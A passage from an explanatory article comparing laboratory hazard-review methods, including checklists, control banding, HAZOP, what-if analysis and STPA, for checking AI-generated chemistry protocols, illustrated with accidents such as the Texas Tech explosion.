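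The last comment is about whether this solution needs to be neutralised at all. The solution contains a zinc salt that harms aquatic life, so it can't go down the drain even after neutralisation. Leaving out the neutralisation would remove the riskiest step. Reviewers who take the steps as given are unlikely to suggest this.

The example also has a small gap, because step 4 carries over the heat hazard from step 3 but refers only to the controls for steps 1 and 2, which don't include watching the temperature.

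According to the guide, job hazard analysis finds hazards before work begins, when it may still be possible to eliminate them, and makes training more consistent. Its drawbacks are that people disagree about how risky something is, novices need guidance throughout, and a reviewer who misses a step will also miss its hazards.

That last problem is especially relevant to AI-generated protocols because they arrive already divided into steps, which a reviewer can copy into the first column. If the model left out cleaning the glassware, the table will have no row for it. The guide recommends watching someone perform the task or do a dry run rather than reviewing only on paper. A dry run is probably even more valuable for an AI-generated protocol, since it may be the first time anyone has tried the procedure.

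### Control banding

Control banding sorts laboratories or processes into a few classes, each with a standard set of controls. The guide's version has four Chemical Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels used for work with microbes. Level 1 covers work comparable to using household chemicals, and level 4 covers work with severe or novel hazards.

The reviewer considers the chemicals, their quantities, the processes and the facilities, and picks the level that fits best. The guide's table then gives the requirements for that level, including training, supervision, ventilation and protective equipment. At level 2, researchers must write down their procedures. At level 3, a peer must review them, and at level 4 the supervisor must.

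Potentially explosive compounds are in level 4, so the work at Texas Tech would have required a written procedure and a supervisor's review, neither of which it had. However, a level 4 rating would not have supplied the missing quantity limit, because under the guide, lead researchers and laboratory managers set their own limits for high-hazard materials.

Control banding gives a quick overview of laboratories that do typical, well-established work, and its single number is easy to communicate. It is less suitable for unusual or highly hazardous activities, for which the guide recommends a more rigorous method. The numbers can also confuse people, because 1 is the most hazardous category in the international system for labelling chemicals but the least hazardous of these four levels.

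Small changes can also gradually move a process into a different band without anyone reassigning it, which the guide calls "procedure drift". The guide recommends reviewing the banding plan every year, but that may be too slow if an AI model proposes a new batch of variants every week.

### Structured development of operating procedures

The guide's most demanding method uses a large table to develop a standard operating procedure (a written set of steps for doing a job correctly and safely) from a detailed scientific protocol. The table's 12 rows include materials, equipment, waste, human factors, the effects of changing the design, and the possibility that hazards will combine.

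For each row, the reviewer identifies specific issues, considers the most likely failure and the worst one, and consults the literature and experienced colleagues. The reviewer then chooses safeguards, asks again what could go wrong, and prepares a "Plan B". After evaluating the hazards individually, the reviewer considers them together. The review produces a completed table and a written procedure based on it.

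In the guide's example, someone plans to use carbon monoxide, a toxic and flammable gas, in a fume hood. The entry on human factors describes the person as a relatively new graduate student with limited English. The student might misunderstand the safety instructions or be unable to call for help. An AI model asked for a carbon monoxide protocol wouldn't have this information unless someone provided it, and a list of chemical hazards would not include it.

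This method can incorporate all the others, but it takes the most time and expertise. The guide recommends that people first get some experience with simpler methods, and that a supervisor review the work of inexperienced users. It also warns that users may miss a hazard even with this method. A laboratory is unlikely to go through the whole table for every variant that an AI model suggests, so it would need to decide which variants to analyze this fully.

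### Why checklists are easy to score

Checklists are well suited to comparing protocols because every reviewer answers the same questions. Two reviewers can compare their answers item by item to see exactly where they disagree. An institution can also count how many laboratories failed each item, and such comparisons are a major benefit according to the guide. Using fixed items also makes it possible to measure coverage, the share of hazards on a reference list that appear in a review or a model's answer.

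The guide says that yes-or-no answers minimise variation between users, while ratings of severity and probability increase it. It presents this as a judgement and gives no measurements to support it. It also acknowledges that yes-or-no answers can oversimplify how serious a hazard is. In a simple count, omitting gloves counts against a protocol as much as omitting the maximum safe quantity of an explosive.

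Vague checklist items can create false agreement between reviewers. The guide's laboratory checklist includes an item on whether "appropriate gloves" are available and worn. According to the guide's control banding table, thin nitrile gloves may be enough for a small splash, but immersing a hand in solvent may call for neoprene or butyl rubber. Two reviewers could therefore both answer "yes" with different gloves in mind. An AI-generated protocol that includes the instruction "wear appropriate gloves" could likewise satisfy the item without helping the reader choose the right gloves.

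Reviewers can agree on every checklist item and all miss a hazard that isn't on the list, so their agreement doesn't mean that the review is complete.

### What a list leaves out

A checklist can look complete even when its author forgot to include an item, because only the items on the form can leave a blank space. Omissions in AI-generated protocols are hard to see for the same reason. The guide calls a checklist a "finite" tool and warns that users tend to limit their assessment to the questions on it. A checklist therefore helps a reviewer notice what the model left out only if the checklist's author thought of it.

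Lists of individual chemicals also don't show what happens when chemicals come into contact or when conditions such as temperature change. For this reason, the Chemical Safety Board concluded in its 2002 study that such lists were an inadequate basis for regulating reactive hazards.

The regulators' list was also short. It included, as highly reactive, only 38 of the 325 substances in the NFPA standard it was based on. By comparison, national and international regulations list over 200,000 chemicals. Board member Gerald Poje told reporters that it was "impossible to solve this complex problem with a fixed list of chemicals", according to EHS Today. The publication also noted that criticising the existing rules was easier than working out what should replace them.

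The problem persisted. The consultancy Primatech describes a later CSB investigation of an explosion at Optima that caused an estimated $33 million in property damage. The chemical involved was not on the regulators' lists, and the company had no process safety management programme.

These findings are about which processes the law covers, so they don't directly show that checklists fail as a way of reviewing protocols. A regulatory list determines whether a company must do a formal hazard analysis, and a chemical's absence from the list can mean that nobody does one. A review checklist can cover mixtures and conditions as well as individual substances. The guide's form for high-hazard chemicals, for example, has a space for incompatibilities.

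But laboratories also use lists to decide what needs a closer look. If a laboratory requires that form only for chemicals on its high-hazard list, a protocol that combines two ordinary reagents may not require it. The two chemicals that killed the truck driver in Michigan could have been missed this way.

Listing every dangerous combination of chemicals would be difficult, because a shelf of 50 has 1,225 possible pairs, and each pair may behave differently depending on the temperature and concentration. Reviewers can instead check only the substances that could come into contact during a particular procedure, including in the waste bottle. The University of Waterloo's *Assessing Chemical Risk in Research Environments* (2022) similarly tells researchers to begin with the hazards of each chemical and then examine them in the context of the project or process.

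### Combining lists with open questions

Reviewers can respond to these weaknesses by keeping the checklist and adding open questions, which have no fixed answers. The American Chemical Society's guide describes a combination of a checklist, what-if analysis and HAZOP that draws on the strengths of each. The checklist makes sure that reviewers consider the familiar hazards, and the open questions give them a chance to find others. However, answers to open questions are harder to count and compare, so a combined review is harder to score than a checklist alone.

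Laboratories can also decide in advance what should prompt a new review. *Performing Hazard Analyses and Setting Triggers for Reevaluation in Lab-Scale Chemical Reactions* (Mattox, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety form developed at the Molecular Foundry, a US Department of Energy research facility. As the title suggests, the approach pairs hazard analysis with triggers for repeating it. A trigger based on batch size might have led the Texas Tech students to stop and ask before scaling up.

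Leggett's *Lab-HIRA* (hazard identification and risk analysis, 2012) is a hybrid method designed for chemical synthesis in research laboratories. The reviewer characterises a planned synthesis using 33 parameters that cover the molecules' hazardous properties and the operating conditions. The method then produces one-word hazard ratings for the reagents, the synthesis step as a whole and the reaction conditions. It also provides a checklist of safeguards that should be in place and working before anyone starts.

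If a rating is "Severe", Lab-HIRA recommends a formal risk analysis before the work begins. This lets a laboratory reserve the slower, more open-ended review for the syntheses that seem to need it most. Rating the reaction conditions separately also addresses part of the CSB's objection to lists of chemicals. But the first stage still relies on a fixed set of 33 parameters. If a hazard falls outside them, the synthesis could get a mild rating and never reach the formal analysis, where someone might have noticed the hazard.

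## Reviewing a protocol by asking how each step could go wrong

A deviation-based review starts from the steps of the protocol instead of a list of known hazards. In the stricter kind, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team generates questions by combining guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", with features of the process, such as temperature and flow.

### How HAZOP began

HAZOP comes from Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British chemical company that in the 1960s often used a technique called critical examination to question management decisions. Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, a profile of the safety adviser who later promoted HAZOP, credits a production manager, Ken Gee, with applying the technique to the design of a new phenol plant. According to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), three people met three days a week for four months and found many hazards and operating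 problems that would otherwise have come as a surprise. Rausand's lecture slides, *HAZOP* (2005), date the origin to 1963, while Crawley's *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (2018) dates it to 1964.

Besides improving safety, the method was meant to address problems in running new plants, which helps explain why "operability" is in its name. Crawley, who co-wrote a standard guide to the method, recalls that one new ICI plant took about three years to reach full capacity and that the company abandoned another within six months of starting it up.

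ICI tested the fully developed method in 1968 and taught the first courses for outsiders in 1974. That year, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people after staff installed a bypass pipe without fully assessing the change. The first course was fully booked. In *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, a review for early-career researchers, Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues (2022) call HAZOP the most widely used form of process hazard analysis.

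### The procedure

Rausand breaks a HAZOP into ten steps, which come down to the following:

1. Divide the process into parts. A part can be a pipe, a vessel or a single operating instruction.
2. State the intention of the part, meaning what it should do and under what conditions.
3. Choose a parameter, such as flow, and combine it with a guide word, such as "no". The result, "no flow", is a deviation.
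4. Work out what could cause the deviation and what its consequences would be.
5. Note the existing safeguards, recommend any further action and name someone to carry it out.
6. Record all this and move on to the next combination.

Suppose the part is a pipe that supplies cooling water to a reactor. "No flow" could result from a blockage or a burst pipe. Without cooling, the reaction could run away and build up enough pressure for the vessel to release its contents. A standby pump with an alarm would be a safeguard.

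Mocellin and colleagues advise teams to first work out the consequences of a deviation as if there were no protective equipment. Otherwise a team might dismiss the deviation because an alarm would catch it, and never discuss what happens if the alarm fails.

Teams often make the mistake of trying to redesign the process during the meeting, when they should be identifying problems. If the team can't tell whether a deviation is dangerous, it records that it needs more information. Rausand recommends sessions of no more than two hours, led by someone with no responsibility for the process.

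### The guide words

There are seven standard guide words, and teams often add others for timing and order. In the table below, the examples for the first seven come from Leggett's matrix for laboratories, which the American Chemical Society reproduces in its guide. The last two examples are from Mocellin and colleagues.

| Guide word | Plain meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | The intended thing does not happen at all | No mixing |
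| More | There is too much of something | Too much added |
| Less | There is too little of something | Lower temperature |
| As well as | Something extra happens too | Additional chemical |
| Part of | Only some of the intended thing happens | Incomplete reaction |
| Reverse | The opposite happens | Reverse flow |
| Other than | Something completely different happens | Wrong chemical |
| Early or late | The timing is wrong | A step takes place late |
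| Before or after | The order is wrong | Heating too early in the sequence |

### How the combinations multiply

Leggett's matrix has 13 parameters and seven guide words, which gives 91 possible combinations. He filled in 64 and left the others blank, usually because they mean little, as with "reverse temperature". The 20 parameters and guide words generate 64 items that someone writing a checklist would have had to think of individually.

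This makes the search systematic, because combining "no" with "agitation" produces the question of whether the stirrer might stop, even if nobody suspected it. But applying all 64 combinations to each step of a ten-step protocol would produce 640 questions. At one minute each, they would take almost 11 hours, or more than five of Rausand's two-hour sessions. A language model could write the questions in seconds, but someone would still have to answer them correctly.

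Teams therefore remove combinations that don't apply. Crawley describes how some teams in the 1980s applied every guide word to every parameter, even when the result was meaningless, and became so used to this that members objected when the leader skipped any. He recommends preparing a separate matrix for each type of process. His example for offshore drilling uses fewer than 40 of 105 possible combinations. One of them is "no communication", which shows that a parameter doesn't have to be physical. But preparing a matrix takes judgement, and if a combination is removed in advance, the team will miss any hazard that only that combination would have revealed.

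Overlap between questions provides some protection. Crawley observes that the same problem often comes up under two different combinations. If a team has a probability S of noticing it each time and a probability F of missing it, the possible results of two attempts are:

(S + F)² = S² + 2SF + F² = 1

The team misses the problem completely only in the last case, F². A team that misses a problem 20% of the time on one attempt would miss it on both attempts 4% of the time. Crawley calls this outcome unlikely but real. The calculation optimistically assumes that the two attempts are independent. A team that doesn't know that two chemicals react will probably miss the danger both times.

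For AI-generated protocols, the choice of parameters may matter even more than the guide words. Leggett's list includes protective equipment, utilities such as power and water, and inerting (using an unreactive gas to keep air out). If a protocol never mentions an inert gas, a reviewer who works through this list will still be prompted to ask whether the experiment needs one, but a reviewer who takes parameters only from the protocol's text won't.

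### Guide words for written procedures

ICI developed HAZOP for large plants that run continuously, where each pipe should carry the same flow all day. A laboratory protocol is a series of actions, so its closest industrial equivalent is a batch process. Crawley says that each step of a batch process needs its own analysis, with different guide words and parameters. In the 1980s, many teams treated batch processes like continuous ones and so overlooked possible outcomes.

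A procedure HAZOP applies the method to written instructions. The team divides the procedure into individual actions and states the intention of each and the conditions under which it should take place. It then applies the guide words to both. "No" means someone skips the step, "more" means they add too much or heat for too long, and "before" or "after" means they do it out of order. "Other than" could mean they pick up the wrong bottle.

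For the Texas Tech students, combining "more" with "quantity" would have raised the question of batch size, and anyone trying to answer it might have noticed the lack of a written limit. They could not have determined the right limit from the guide words alone.

According to Mocellin and colleagues, deviations in a procedure HAZOP generally have human causes, including poor lighting, too many alarms and badly written instructions. The wording of a protocol is therefore part of the review. For example, if "add the solution" could refer to either of two solutions, it is a possible cause of the deviation "wrong chemical".

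Procedures also need attention because many accidents happen while conditions are changing. *Performing HAZOP of Startup/Shutdown Procedures* (2013), a conference presentation, reports that about 65% of process safety incidents occur during start-up or shutdown, even though most risk assessments focus on normal operation. Many bench experiments consist almost entirely of starting, changing and stopping things. The presentation recommends going through the procedure step by step and considering missing steps, delays and changes in sequence.

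A procedure HAZOP can also show that the instructions themselves are unsafe. Crawley and a co-author revised their HAZOP guide after a fatal accident in a batch process in which a written procedure controlled the rate and order of chemical additions. The 2015 edition demonstrated a HAZOP of a procedure, and one unexpected conclusion was that the original procedure was dangerous.

Like job hazard analysis, this method is weaker when the protocol omits a step, because even the guide word "no", which covers skipped steps, applies only to steps in the text. Mocellin and colleagues recommend demonstrating the equipment as part of an academic HAZOP, which gives the team a chance to notice actions that nobody wrote down.

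### What-if analysis

The American Chemical Society describes what-if analysis as structured brainstorming. The researcher who knows the experiment best leads the group through it step by step, and the group suggests "what if" questions. For each question, they record the answer, its probability and consequences, and a recommendation. If they consider the risk acceptable, they write "no action" so that later readers know they discussed it.

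The method requires little training. In many laboratories, the team may be just the one or two people who designed the experiment. The guide recommends including someone new to the work, who may notice things that more experienced colleagues no longer see.

The questions can cover human errors, utilities, equipment and personal protection. For example, a team might ask what happens if the power fails, and then what happens if it comes back on by itself. The second question could lead them to choose equipment that someone has to restart manually.

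The questions people ask depend partly on what they can see. The guide shows a detailed schematic of a solvent-drying apparatus and then a drawing of a rotary evaporator, a common device for removing solvent. It suggests that the second picture is more likely to make a reader think of a badly connected water hose, which can leak and flood several floors of a building. An AI-generated protocol that consists only of text has no pictures to prompt such questions, so reviewers may need to draw the apparatus or go and look at it.

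The main weakness of what-if analysis is that nobody may ask the right question. To reduce this risk, the guide suggests adding HAZOP-style questions:

- If the experiment needs something, such as cooling or stirring, what if it stops?
- What if there is too much or too little of it?
- What if someone forgets to open or close a valve, or does so at the wrong time?
- If something is incompatible with the experiment, such as air or moisture, what if it gets in?

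In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts from the equipment, lists the ways each component could fail, and traces the effects. The American Chemical Society suggests FMEA for highly complex equipment whose failure could have severe consequences. Crawley recommends considering it for critical equipment because a HAZOP can overlook a badly specified part.

### A published example: heating a flammable liquid

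The guide includes a what-if analysis of using a stirring hotplate with a flammable liquid. Virginia Tech's *Flammable Liquid “What-If” Example* reprints it for the university's own laboratories. It has 12 "what if" questions and 27 possible outcomes. A selection, in condensed form, is as follows:

| What if? | Possible outcome | Probability | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses the hotplate on an unventilated bench | Vapour builds up and ignites, or people breathe it | High | Use a fume hood |
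| The fume hood's fan breaks down | Vapour builds up near ignition sources | Moderate | Connect the hotplate's power to the exhaust monitor |
| The power fails | The reaction becomes unstable | Very high | Review all possible reactions and outcomes |
| The hotplate supplies too much heat | The liquid gets hotter than its flash point, at which its vapour can ignite | Moderate | Control the hotplate with a temperature sensor |
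| Stirring stops | Part of the liquid overheats and the vessel fails | Very high | Control the hotplate with a temperature sensor |
| Heating goes on too long | An open container boils dry | High | Add a timer and a temperature sensor |
| Gas remains in the equipment when someone opens it | The vessel breaks | High | Use a container with pressure relief, not a closed one |

Several of these questions match entries in Leggett's matrix, including too much heat, loss of stirring and heating for too long. A reviewer can come up with the first question without a guide word by thinking about where the hotplate might be.

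The first row covers breathing the vapour, which GPT-4o missed in a similar hotplate scenario. The table is only slightly better on burns, which GPT-4o also missed. It includes advice not to handle a hot vessel, but as a way to prevent spills.

The outcome "reaction unsuccessful" appears five times in the full table. It is an operability problem rather than a hazard, and it gives researchers another reason to do the exercise, since asking the same questions can prevent a failed experiment.

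The recommendations vary in quality. Six of them tell the researcher not to leave the reaction unattended, which works only if the researcher stays. The guide quotes Kletz's warning that people who know what to do, and want to do it, will still sometimes forget. Kletz thought that more training or punishment would not prevent this, and that employers should either accept occasional mistakes or change the work so that mistakes are less likely. By that standard, a sensor that turns off the heat is a better safeguard than an instruction to keep watching.

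Another recommendation, to "conduct a review of all possible reactions and outcomes", appears five times. Following it would require a different analysis. The team established that losing power or stirring could cause an unintended reaction, but the table doesn't include the reaction or a method for identifying it. A reviewer who copied this row into an AI-generated protocol would record the concern without resolving it.

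The probabilities are also ambiguous. The table gives power failure a "very high" probability, which presumably means that harm is likely if the power fails, not that the laboratory often loses power. Two teams could easily interpret the column differently.

The guide uses real accidents to teach the same way of thinking. In one, someone switched the gas in a glove box (a sealed chamber with built-in gloves) from a non-flammable hydrogen mixture to pure hydrogen, causing an explosion. The switch might have looked like a minor change of supply. Asking what would happen with the new gas could have led to a review of the whole setup.

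### Researchers who carried out their own HAZOPs

In its Texas Tech report, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) cites a 2009 paper by Zakzeski as a model for academic laboratories. Researchers in an engineering laboratory learned to carry out HAZOPs, audited themselves and brought in outside auditors. The CSB reasoned that university safety staff can't know the particular hazards of every project, so researchers and others with similar backgrounds may notice hazards the staff would miss. It also saw the process as a chance for professors to teach students how to identify hazards.

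The example shows that academic researchers can learn the method, but the CSB gives no figures on how many hazards they found that a simpler review would have missed.

The same report contains a less encouraging chart, which the CSB abbreviated from guidelines by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body. The chart recommends HAZOP for pilot plants and routine operation but not for research and development. For research, it recommends what-if analysis, among other methods, but not a checklist alone. The guidelines are for industry, so the chart may reflect how industry carries out HAZOP more than the value of its questions.

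### Steps without a clear intention

A team can't identify a departure from the plan if it doesn't know what the plan is. Mocellin and colleagues warn that a HAZOP may be less effective in research, where the outcome may be uncertain. Even in a plant, relevant information is often scattered across several documents. An AI-generated protocol may specify 30 minutes of stirring without explaining why, so a reviewer can't tell whether stopping at 20 minutes would be harmless or would leave something reactive in the flask.

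Mocellin and colleagues respond that a HAZOP can start at different levels of detail. For laboratories and pilot plants, they recommend the two earliest levels, which cover the basic hazards of the materials and a draft of the process. They tried this on an early plan, with only a rough flow diagram, for turning lactose from dairy waste into lactic acid. They identified several possible risks, and the exercise led to considerably more equipment, instruments and safeguards.

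In a procedure HAZOP, the team must also write down the intention of each step. If neither the researcher nor the AI model can give a convincing intention for a step, the team has found a gap before applying any guide words.

### Teams without the right experience

The prompt "more temperature" is useful only if someone on the review team knows what the material does when it gets hot. Rausand's basic team for a plant has five specialists, including a process engineer and a safety engineer. A student and a supervisor may know the chemistry well but little about pressure equipment, or the other way round.

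This is a particular concern for reactive hazards. Mocellin and colleagues think that research teams may overlook the less obvious ones, including incompatible chemicals. They also warn that the formal structure of a HAZOP can make people feel they have been thorough.

Crawley considers the meeting leader's skill more important than the other members' training. A good leader asks what would happen if a particular pump stopped, and then what else could stop the flow, rather than just reciting "no flow". The leader should also notice a raised eyebrow or a hesitant "errr!" from someone who disagrees but doesn't want to interrupt. Leaders should not identify the problems themselves, since this discourages the team.

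Crawley also recommends that teams study accident databases beforehand. This is harder for academic laboratories, whose accidents are less well recorded. They can instead invite researchers who have done similar experiments, as the American Chemical Society suggests, or use outside auditors, as Zakzeski's laboratory did.

### The time it takes

According to Mocellin and colleagues, a university HAZOP with dozens of revisions can require several hundred hours of meetings and technicians' time. They consider this unworkable for students, because a master's degree takes less than two years and a European doctorate only three. Hiring an outside company can cost more than the equipment for the experiment. Researchers also change reagents and conditions often, and it isn't obvious which changes should require another meeting.

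Longer meetings don't necessarily help. Crawley has seen teams become mentally exhausted within five minutes, and he thinks it is best to stop when that happens, even halfway through a part.

He replies to complaints about cost that the problems a HAZOP could have prevented are expensive too. This is persuasive for a plant that will run for decades, but less so for an experiment that someone may do once. Mocellin and colleagues agree that a full HAZOP isn't justified where the risk is slight, and recommend a less demanding method for frequent changes. For many AI-generated protocols, that would probably mean a what-if analysis with a few HAZOP questions added, and a full HAZOP only for the most dangerous work.

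### Deviations that happen together

A HAZOP team normally considers one deviation at a time, but accidents often involve several. The Texas Tech accident combined an oversized batch, an untested assumption about solvent and missing goggles. A team could discuss each of these separately and still underestimate their combined risk. Mocellin and colleagues also say that HAZOP is poor at representing how a deviation in one part of a system spreads to others.

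Teams usually respond by following each consequence further. In the cooling-water example, the team continues from the loss of flow to the runaway reaction and the release of chemicals. In a simpler example, the hotplate table's entry for power failure refers the reader to the entries for loss of heat and loss of stirring, because one power cut would cause both and stop the fume hood as well. This works for deviations with a common cause. Two unrelated failures at the same time are harder to find, and Mocellin and colleagues recommend using HAZOP alongside other methods, including fault tree analysis.

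### Hazards in a protocol that goes to plan

Some experiments are dangerous even when everyone follows the instructions. The laboratory in Hawaii stored hydrogen and oxygen in the same tank. The American Chemical Society's what-if table for gas cylinders includes the case where oxygen is in the apparatus when someone introduces a flammable gas, and lists an explosion as a danger. But the Hawaii laboratory planned to have oxygen in the tank, so a team looking only for deviations might have asked what would happen if there was too much oxygen or none, and accepted the intended mixture as normal.

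If a protocol doesn't mention a fume hood, someone who works on an open bench is still following it correctly, so a missing safeguard isn't a deviation.

The American Chemical Society instructs teams doing a what-if analysis to consider what may happen both when the experiment goes as planned and when it doesn't. In the earliest level of HAZOP that Mocellin and colleagues describe, the team similarly identifies the basic hazards of the materials and operations and collects information on past accidents. In Hawaii, either approach could have led the team to question the mixture itself, provided someone on the team knew it could explode.

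## Reviewing a protocol with a model of the system

In a model-based review, the reviewer first describes how the system works and then searches the description for ways the system could cause harm. A control model covers who or what gives each instruction and how they learn what happened next. A chemical model covers how substances behave when they meet, heat up or become concentrated. At Texas Tech, a reviewer with a control model might have noticed that nobody was required to tell the professors how large a batch was. A reviewer with a chemical model might have estimated the energy in ten grams of the compound.

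### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The main control-based method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Her *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) sets out the theory of accidents behind it.

Engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events. In an example from Leveson's book, moisture corrodes a tank, the metal weakens, and the tank bursts under pressure. Engineers can break the chain with a protective coating or thicker metal. Leveson accepts that this approach works well for simple physical failures, but argues that it misses accidents in which every part works as specified.

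One such accident destroyed the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft with engines to slow its descent. When its landing legs unfolded, their sensors produced false signals, as engineers would have expected. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The legs and the software both worked as designed, but the software requirements did not account for the false signals.

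Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when the controls on a system fail to keep it within safe limits, either because a part breaks or because working parts interact badly. Controls include valves and alarms as well as procedures, training, supervisors and regulations. Leveson applied this theory to a chemical plant accident in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*.

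The theory separates reliability from safety. Workers who follow a procedure exactly are reliable, but if the procedure is wrong, they may cause an accident that departing from it might have prevented. By this definition, a robot that carries out every line of an AI-generated protocol is reliable even if the protocol lacks a quantity limit.

### The four steps of STPA

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides STPA into four steps. John Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* demonstrates them on a chemical reactor. A toxic catalyst flows into the reactor and starts a reaction that produces heat and pressure, while water and a condenser provide cooling.

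**Losses and hazards.** The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, which for the reactor are deaths from toxic exposure and economic loss, and then the hazards that could lead to them. STPA uses "hazard" more narrowly than most laboratory guides, to mean a state of the whole system that will cause a loss in the worst conditions. A room full of benzene vapour would count, but benzene in a bottle would not. The reactor's two hazards are releasing the toxic chemical and being unable to make the product. The handbook recommends listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, since a long list makes omissions harder to notice.

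The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram of what controls what. For the reactor, the operator is at the top and can tell a computer to start or stop the process. The computer can open or close two valves, one for the catalyst and one for the cooling water. The valves control the flow of both into the plant, which is at the bottom. Commands go down the diagram, and feedback about the state of the plant goes up.

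The diagram shows who can send a command, but doesn't assume that anyone will obey it. Each controller also has rules for making decisions and information about the current state of the system, which may be wrong. For a person, Leveson and Thomas equate the rules with operating procedures and the information with a mental model. A laboratory protocol supplies only the rules, so to complete the diagram a reviewer would have to add what the person at the bench can see or measure and who can tell them to stop.

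**Unsafe control actions.** An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. There are four types:

- Someone or something fails to give a command that the system needs.
- They give a command that is dangerous in the circumstances.
- They give a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- They stop a continuing command too soon or keep it going too long.

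Thomas applies these types to the computer's four commands. In condensed form, the results are as follows:

| Command | Dangerous if not given | Dangerous if given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water valve | When the catalyst valve is open | – | More than X seconds after the catalyst valve opens | When the catalyst valve is open |
| Close water valve | – | While the catalyst valve is open | Before the catalyst valve closes | – |
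| Open catalyst valve | – | When the water valve is not open | More than X seconds before the water valve opens | – |
| Close catalyst valve | When the water valve is closed | – | More than X seconds after the water valve closes | When the water valve is closed |

Closing the water valve is normal at the end of a run and dangerous only while catalyst can still flow in, so every entry in the table has to include its context. The analyst then turns each entry into a rule, such as "the computer must open the water valve whenever the catalyst valve is open". The table shows that there must be a time limit, X, but doesn't give its value. The value depends on how fast the reaction heats up, which the control structure doesn't include.

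Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail. Mocellin and colleagues give HAZOP teams similar advice.

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe control action could happen. The computer might open the catalyst valve without cooling because a sensor wrongly reported that the water valve was open, or because its program contained a mistake. The analyst also considers how a correct command could fail, for example if the water valve sticks when the computer signals it to open. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) includes flawed assumptions and missing design requirements among the causes that STPA can help anticipate, and both are common in protocols.

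### How quickly the analysis grows

The reactor table has 16 cells, of which Thomas filled ten. Larger systems produce far more. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, who wanted language models to do some of this work, give the example of a small system with five components and 20 control actions:

20 control actions × 4 types = 80 possible unsafe control actions

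80 unsafe control actions × 4 types of scenario = 320 possible loss scenarios

They warn that the number of scenarios can grow exponentially. In this calculation it grows linearly, by 16 for each extra control action, but 320 is already a lot for a small system. The total is also only a guide, because a cell may be empty, as six are in the reactor table, or contain several different unsafe actions.

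A protocol can easily contain 20 instructions. A laboratory could reduce the work of reviewing them by starting with the worst losses, such as death or serious injury, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends. That paper cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects whose discovery at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The paper considers the engineers' effort modest, which may be true for a service that runs all year, but few researchers could spend five months reviewing an experiment they plan to run twice.

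### What a control model can add to a HAZOP

STPA can help identify plans that are dangerous even when everyone follows them, which a HAZOP may miss. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to assume that the specified functions are safe or that the requirements are correct. If a protocol omits a fume hood, for instance, an analyst can list "flammable vapour builds up where someone is working" as a hazard, look for whatever is supposed to prevent it, and discover that nothing does.

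STPA also puts people and machines in the same diagram. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses it for a robot that helps with breast X-rays, and includes human operators among the elements that can affect safety. The paper also counts commands with inappropriate content as unsafe control actions. In a laboratory, this could be an instruction to add a reagent at the right moment but in ten times the right amount. The handbook puts excessive amounts under the second type, a command that is dangerous in the circumstances.

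The method is weaker on purely physical dangers. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure usually does not show how close components are to each other or how a fire would spread. A correct diagram of who controls two bottles could easily omit that the bottles are on the same shelf or that their contents react.

### Why reactions run away

A chemical model can help fill that gap. Many reactions release heat, and they usually go faster as they get hotter. According to the European Union's Major Accident Hazards Bureau (MAHB), the heat a reaction produces can increase exponentially with temperature, while a reactor's cooling capacity increases only linearly.

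Suppose a flask is 20 °C warmer than the bath that cools it, and the cooling just balances the heat from the reaction. If the flask warms by another 20 °C, the temperature difference doubles, and so does the cooling. But as a rule of thumb, a reaction's speed doubles with every 10 °C, so the reaction now produces about four times as much heat. The flask keeps getting hotter, and the gap between heating and cooling widens until the reactants run out or the equipment fails.

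A larger batch is harder to cool because it has less surface area relative to its volume. If every dimension of a vessel doubles, its volume increases eightfold but its surface area only fourfold. A reaction that was easy to cool in a small flask may therefore run away in a large one, even if only the quantities in the protocol change.

### Tools for predicting reactions

In its 2002 study, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) described two computer tools and a group of laboratory tests that can help identify reactive hazards. The tools are the Chemical Reactivity Worksheet, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and CHETAH (Chemical Thermodynamic and Energy Release Evaluation), from the standards organisation ASTM. The tests are forms of calorimetry, which measures the heat that a real sample gives off.

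| Method | What the user supplies | What it returns | What it can't predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Reactivity Worksheet | Names of chemicals | Special hazards of each, including reactions with air or water, and predicted reactions between pairs | Effects of a third substance, or of the exact amounts and conditions in an experiment |
| CHETAH | The make-up of a substance, mixture or reaction | Estimated energy and certain reactive hazards | How fast the energy will come out |
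| Screening calorimetry | A small sample | Heat released and the temperature at which release begins | How much gas forms and how high the pressure goes |
| Adiabatic calorimetry | A larger sample | Temperature rise, speed of reaction and, in a closed vessel, pressure | Behaviour of mixtures or conditions that nobody tested |

The Worksheet is the easiest of these to use on a protocol. In 2002 it covered more than 4,000 common chemicals. A reviewer can enter everything the protocol uses, plus whatever is already in the waste bottle, and get a prediction for each pair. A computer can easily check every pair on a shelf of 50 chemicals, which would be tedious by hand. The predictions form a type of interaction matrix, a grid that shows which combinations are hazardous. Seven of the nine companies that answered the CSB's survey used such grids, mostly for two chemicals at a time. A grid of pairs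 can miss a reaction that needs a third substance as a catalyst.

CHETAH is useful for substances that may not be in any database of known accidents, because it calculates energy from theory. But the CSB points out that the speed of a reaction can determine how severe the hazard is. Wood, for example, contains a lot of energy but releases it slowly enough to heat a house. A high energy estimate can't establish by itself that a mixture will explode, but it is a reason to investigate further.

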